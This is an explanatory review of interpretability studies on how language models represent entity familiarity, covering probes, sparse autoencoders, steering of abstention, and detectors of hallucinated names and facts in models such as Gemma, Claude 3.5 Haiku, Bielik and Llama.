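A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for familiarity, researchers run the model on questions about well-known and unknown names and record the activations at a fixed point, such as the end of the question. They fit a weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is high for well-known names and low for unknown ones, then test the probe on new names. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a random well-known name scores higher than a random unknown one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

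A probe tests for a difference that researchers chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds patterns without labeled examples. It learns to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few patterns from a very large set. Each pattern is a direction, a fixed list of numbers that the autoencoder can add in larger or smaller amounts. Researchers work out what a direction represents by checking which texts activate it.

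Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. If adding an "unknown name" direction makes the model abstain, that direction can affect what the model does, whereas a probe can show only that activations and familiarity are correlated.

### Directions for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such directions in two Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters). They asked each model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and excluded the rest. Then they searched for directions that were active on one group of names and inactive on the other.

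A few directions separated the groups well for all four entity types, most clearly in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the best "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on the nonexistent film "20 Angry Men". Such directions were also active more often on real songs released after the models' training cutoff, so they don't respond only to odd spellings and altered titles.

The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. It already declined some of them, and strengthening the unknown direction made it decline almost all of them. Strengthening the known direction reduced refusals slightly and could make the model invent an answer about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

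The researchers added a direction about twice as large as the activations themselves. An intervention of that size shows that the direction can control abstention, but not how much it normally does. In a second test, they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the unknown direction, and refusals fell sharply. This test is more informative about the direction's role in normal use.

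Ferrando and colleagues also studied attention heads that help the model recall facts by carrying them from the name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These heads attended less to unknown names. Strengthening the unknown direction made them attend less even to known names, but it had only a small effect on the model's answer when the researchers asked whether it knew the name.

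The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been taught to abstain. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training connects abstention to a signal that already exists in the base model. Kang and colleagues' experiments fit this idea, because their models learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions in general after seeing examples of abstention.

### A default of declining to answer

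In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced what determines whether Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. They built a copy of the model from more interpretable parts, called features, and traced which features contributed to a particular word. They tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing the same features in the real model.

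Without the formatting of a chat, Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball. When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
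3. If the model recognizes the name, as it does with Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups.
4. The model then gives the answer that its other features favor, in this case basketball.

A model can fabricate an answer when it recognizes a name but has not stored the fact requested. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Asked for one by Josh Batson, a less prominent researcher and a co-author of the study that reports this experiment, it declined. Some of the features for known names were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, Haiku declined that question too.

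The model was therefore less likely to invent things about the more obscure researcher. If this account is right, a model that declines by default is most likely to invent things about people whose names it has seen often without learning much about them, such as those in long author lists. The account could also explain why models in *HalluLens* accepted more invented businesses as real in places with a moderate number of mentions than in the most obscure places.

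The evidence comes from a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also had to make large changes to the features, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan. The four steps are probably only part of the mechanism.

### Popularity in ten steps

Both studies mainly compared known entities with unknown ones. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested whether the signal also rises gradually with popularity, using Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each type, Brzezinka chose 300 real names in ten equal groups by page views on Polish Wikipedia and added 60 made-up ones, for a total of 1,440 names.

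The 12 models belong to four families. Developers trained Bielik for Polish from the start and made PLLuM by training existing models further on Polish text. Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are multilingual models without a focus on Polish. For each model, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate names in the three most popular groups from made-up names, using activations from the end of a question in Polish, such as "Who is Adam Mickiewicz?"

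The table shows the largest model in each family. The figures for correct answers cover the most popular tenth of real names, and those for refusals cover 1,600 answers per model, including 400 about made-up names.

| | Bielik-11B | PLLuM-12B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC for real against made-up names | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Correlation of probe score with page views, real names only | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
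| Correct answers about the most popular names | 68% | 43% | 25% of those it answered | 16% |
| Refusals | 0 | 0 | 779 | 0 |

The probe separated real names from made-up ones in every model family. Among real names, its score followed popularity only in the Polish-adapted models, where correlations ranged from 0.28 to 0.57, while no Gemma-4 or Qwen3 model exceeded 0.11. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since even the smallest Bielik, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.35.

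Brzezinka also compared two PLLuM models with the models they were built from. The correlation rose from 0.10 in Mistral-NeMo-12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM version, and from 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.36 in its PLLuM version. The models in each pair share a design and size, so this is better evidence that exposure to Polish text produces the graded signal than a comparison of unrelated families would be. The PLLuM models had also been trained to follow instructions, which could account for some of the increase.

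The separation of real from made-up names is harder to interpret. A classifier given only the letters of the names reached an AUROC of up to 0.79, so the made-up names must look slightly different from real ones. Qwen3-14B's probe scored just 0.07 higher. The model's activations may reflect how natural a name looks as well as whether the name appeared in its training data. The correlation with page views avoids this problem because it uses only real names.

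Changing the question from Polish to English while keeping the same names hardly affected the probes. In six models tested on an earlier set of names, the probes kept 96–101% of their AUROC. When Brzezinka also switched to names the probes had not been trained on, those for the Bielik models kept 98–100%, but those for the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74–93%.

In Bielik-11B, the share of correct answers rose with the signal, from 6% for the least popular tenth of names to 68% for the most popular tenth. Popularity could drive both trends. But the probe's score still helped predict errors by Bielik-11B and Qwen3-14B after Brzezinka controlled for page views and type of entity, so the score contains some information that page views do not.

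### Models that carry the signal and answer anyway

Qwen3-14B never declined to answer a question, although a probe could distinguish most of the made-up names from the real ones. Most of its five answers per name were correct for only seven of 240 real names. In an earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), Brzezinka found the same pattern in four Bielik models. Probes separated famous from made-up names almost perfectly in all four, but the models declined only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes. A signal that researchers can read has no effect on fabrication unless training has connected it to abstaining.

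Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four largest models that refused to answer, and its refusals depended on more than familiarity. It refused 52–64% of the time for real people, depending on their occupation, but only 3% for cities. In the smaller set used for steering, it refused 81% of questions about obscure real athletes and 64% of those about made-up ones.

Brzezinka steered this model along a familiarity direction, the average difference between its activations for famous athletes and for obscure or made-up ones. Steering toward "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering toward "familiar" cut refusals about obscure or made-up athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies of athletes who don't exist. Steering along random directions of the same size never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense.

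The experiment used 42 athletes of each kind, and Brzezinka calculated the direction from the same athletes. Brzezinka also kept steering the model while it wrote its answer. The experiment shows that the direction can switch abstention on and off in this model, but the model may normally decide in another way. Brzezinka found a separate direction in a later layer that also affected refusals. Subtracting it halved refusals about obscure and made-up athletes, while adding it had no effect on refusals about famous ones.

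Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined why a model answers even when its activations contain a warning. They gave ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters a mix of answerable questions and unanswerable ones, such as questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Before the first word of each reply, they compared the model's strongest tendency to begin an answer with its strongest tendency to begin an abstention.

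This difference separated the two kinds of question with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favored answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to a small share of each model's components, typically about 5%. The components that promote answering act in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, which are often too weak to reverse the outcome. Even strengthening the abstaining components a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models favored answering.

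This order differs from the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model declines by default and recognition overrides that default. Differences in training might explain this. The questions also differ. A passage that lacks the answer shows the model that something is wrong, while a question about an obscure person usually doesn't.

A small classifier that used these components' activations to decide whether to answer or abstain was right 12.2 percentage points more often than the models were on their own. The activations therefore contained useful information that the models' replies did not reflect.

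### Traces of how often the model saw a fact

Brzezinka used page views as a proxy for popularity. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, instead counted how often names appear in the training text. For each of 25 kinds of fact, they fitted a single linear formula that should turn the model's representation of any subject into its representation of the answer. For instruments, the formula should turn the representation of Miles Davis into that of "trumpet", and the representation of Cat Stevens into that of "guitar". If the formula captures what the model does, using it to edit Davis's representation toward "guitar" should make the model give that answer.

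In the OLMo models, the success of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text, and at 0.66 with how often the subject appeared at all. Accuracy on trivia questions showed the same pattern. In two models with 6 and 7 billion parameters, the edits became reliable once the subject-answer pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together about 1,000 to 2,000 times on average. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the threshold was about 4,000.

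Models can recall facts even when the counts fall below those figures. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. It must have recalled many of those facts in a way that the formula does not capture.

The researchers also used the representations to estimate how often terms appeared in the training text. For single answers such as "The Beatles", about 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, but some were far off. "Princess Diana" appeared 27,094 times in one model's training text, but the estimate was 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's. Estimates of how often a subject and answer appeared together were barely better than guessing the average, so the method can't yet reliably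 estimate the count that matters most for fabrication.

Simpler measures also reflect exposure. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that the probability a model gives to a name correlated with page views, with an average correlation of 0.70 across 22 models. Mozafari and colleagues found that models' judgments of which entity is more popular follow how often the entities appear in the training text more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity.

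### Recognizing a name is not knowing the facts

Brzezinka's earlier study shows that a model can recognize famous names and still get facts about those people wrong. The signal for famous names was near its maximum even in the smallest Bielik model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Under a strict standard, that model gave fully correct answers about none of 42 famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19. Under a more lenient standard, which overlooked omissions and answers that were cut short, the counts were 6 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a false achievement, such as a world championship title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski.

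A strong association with a familiar name can also lead a model to a wrong answer. If a model claims that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, it is using something it learned about Obama. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates such errors from those that hardly depend on the name. The researchers blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its prediction changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as an association error.

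Probes on Llama 3 8B reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.93 when separating correct answers from errors that involved no association, but only 0.58–0.69 when separating correct answers from association errors. The model's activations were similar whether the association led to a right or wrong answer, so the probes could detect that the model was recalling something but not whether it was true.

This weakness mostly affects answers about well-known subjects, because almost none of the answers about the least-viewed subjects were association errors. A probe could therefore catch most of the likely fabrications about an obscure person. Page views did nearly as well, with an AUROC of 0.87 for errors without an association, but many obscure subjects have no page views.

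The same difference limits how well training can teach a model to decline questions. The researchers trained the model to decline questions that had led to errors without an association. It then declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but 28% of those that led to association errors. It also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Checking before or after the answer

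A familiarity probe can flag an unfamiliar name before the model replies, so a system could send the question to a search engine instead of letting the model guess. Other detectors examine the finished answer. Brzezinka compared the two approaches on 320 names per model.

The probe separated real names from made-up ones better than every method that required an answer first. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers disagree. Semantic entropy was more consistent at predicting wrong answers about real names, scoring 0.76 to 0.81 in all four models, while the probe scored 0.72 to 0.91 in three of them and 0.41 in Gemma-4-12B. The 0.41 is misleading because the judge counted most of Gemma's refusals as correct, and those refusals were mostly about unfamiliar names.

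In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with up to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. In all five models with at least 410 million parameters, the probability the model gave to its own answer predicted errors better than a probe did, by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC. This check is simpler than a probe, but it requires the model to write its answer first, which a probe does not.

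Roy and colleagues also steered the models along the direction that their probes used to detect errors. None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected a wrong answer. The steering changed a single layer at a single point, and a broader intervention might do better. But no steering direction can supply a fact that the model lacks. Steering in Gemma changed whether the model answered, which doesn't require the missing fact.

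### Flagging inventions as the model writes

One score for a whole question can't show which claims in a biography are false. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built probes that score each word as the model produces it. To get training data, they had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for the names, dates and citations in thousands of replies and label each as supported or not.

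On long replies from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. A version with small trained additions to the model's layers reached 0.90, and it caught 72% of the unsupported items when set to wrongly flag 10% of the supported ones. At that setting, if one item in ten were invented, a reply with 100 items would get about seven correct flags and nine false alarms.

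The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of a sample of 50, and in a separate test Claude flagged 15.8% of the details that the researchers had left unchanged. Obeso and colleagues also counted an item as invented when Claude found too little information to decide. As with FActScore, this can mislabel true but undocumented details about obscure people as inventions.

The researchers then made the system abstain whenever a score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B answered about 80% of questions without this check, and fewer than 30% of its answers were right. The check made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing fabrication meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. Obeso and colleagues consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

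Speed is less of an obstacle. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that its probes took 1 to 7 milliseconds, while generating a reply took more than four seconds. Newer designs such as *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) can run either before or after the model answers.

### Whose knowledge a probe measures

A probe can detect a model's inventions without using that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues trained probes on five models, then had each model read replies written by the others. The AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe checked its own model's replies. *Grounding Probes* (2026) also uses a separate model to read answers that other models wrote from supplied documents, and a probe on the reader's activations detects unsupported content.

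In these cases, the probe may be detecting that a claim looks doubtful to the reader, or that a passage is worded like an invention. Its success therefore doesn't show that the model that wrote the answer had any internal sign of its ignorance. Probes that read only the question, as in Brzezinka's study, aren't affected by the wording of the answer but can still pick up clues in the name.

Some test sets contain misleading clues. *PARALLAX* (2026) points out that GPT-4 wrote the answers in MedHallu, a medical test, while it could see the correct answer. A detector can therefore score well by measuring how closely each answer's wording matches the correct answer, without finding anything that would help with an ordinary reply.

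Most of this evidence comes from open models with no more than 14 billion parameters, because researchers need access to a model's activations. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku are the main exceptions, and both date from 2024. The subjects tested are also less obscure than many that users ask about. Every real name in Brzezinka's graded test, even in the least popular tenth, has a Polish Wikipedia article.
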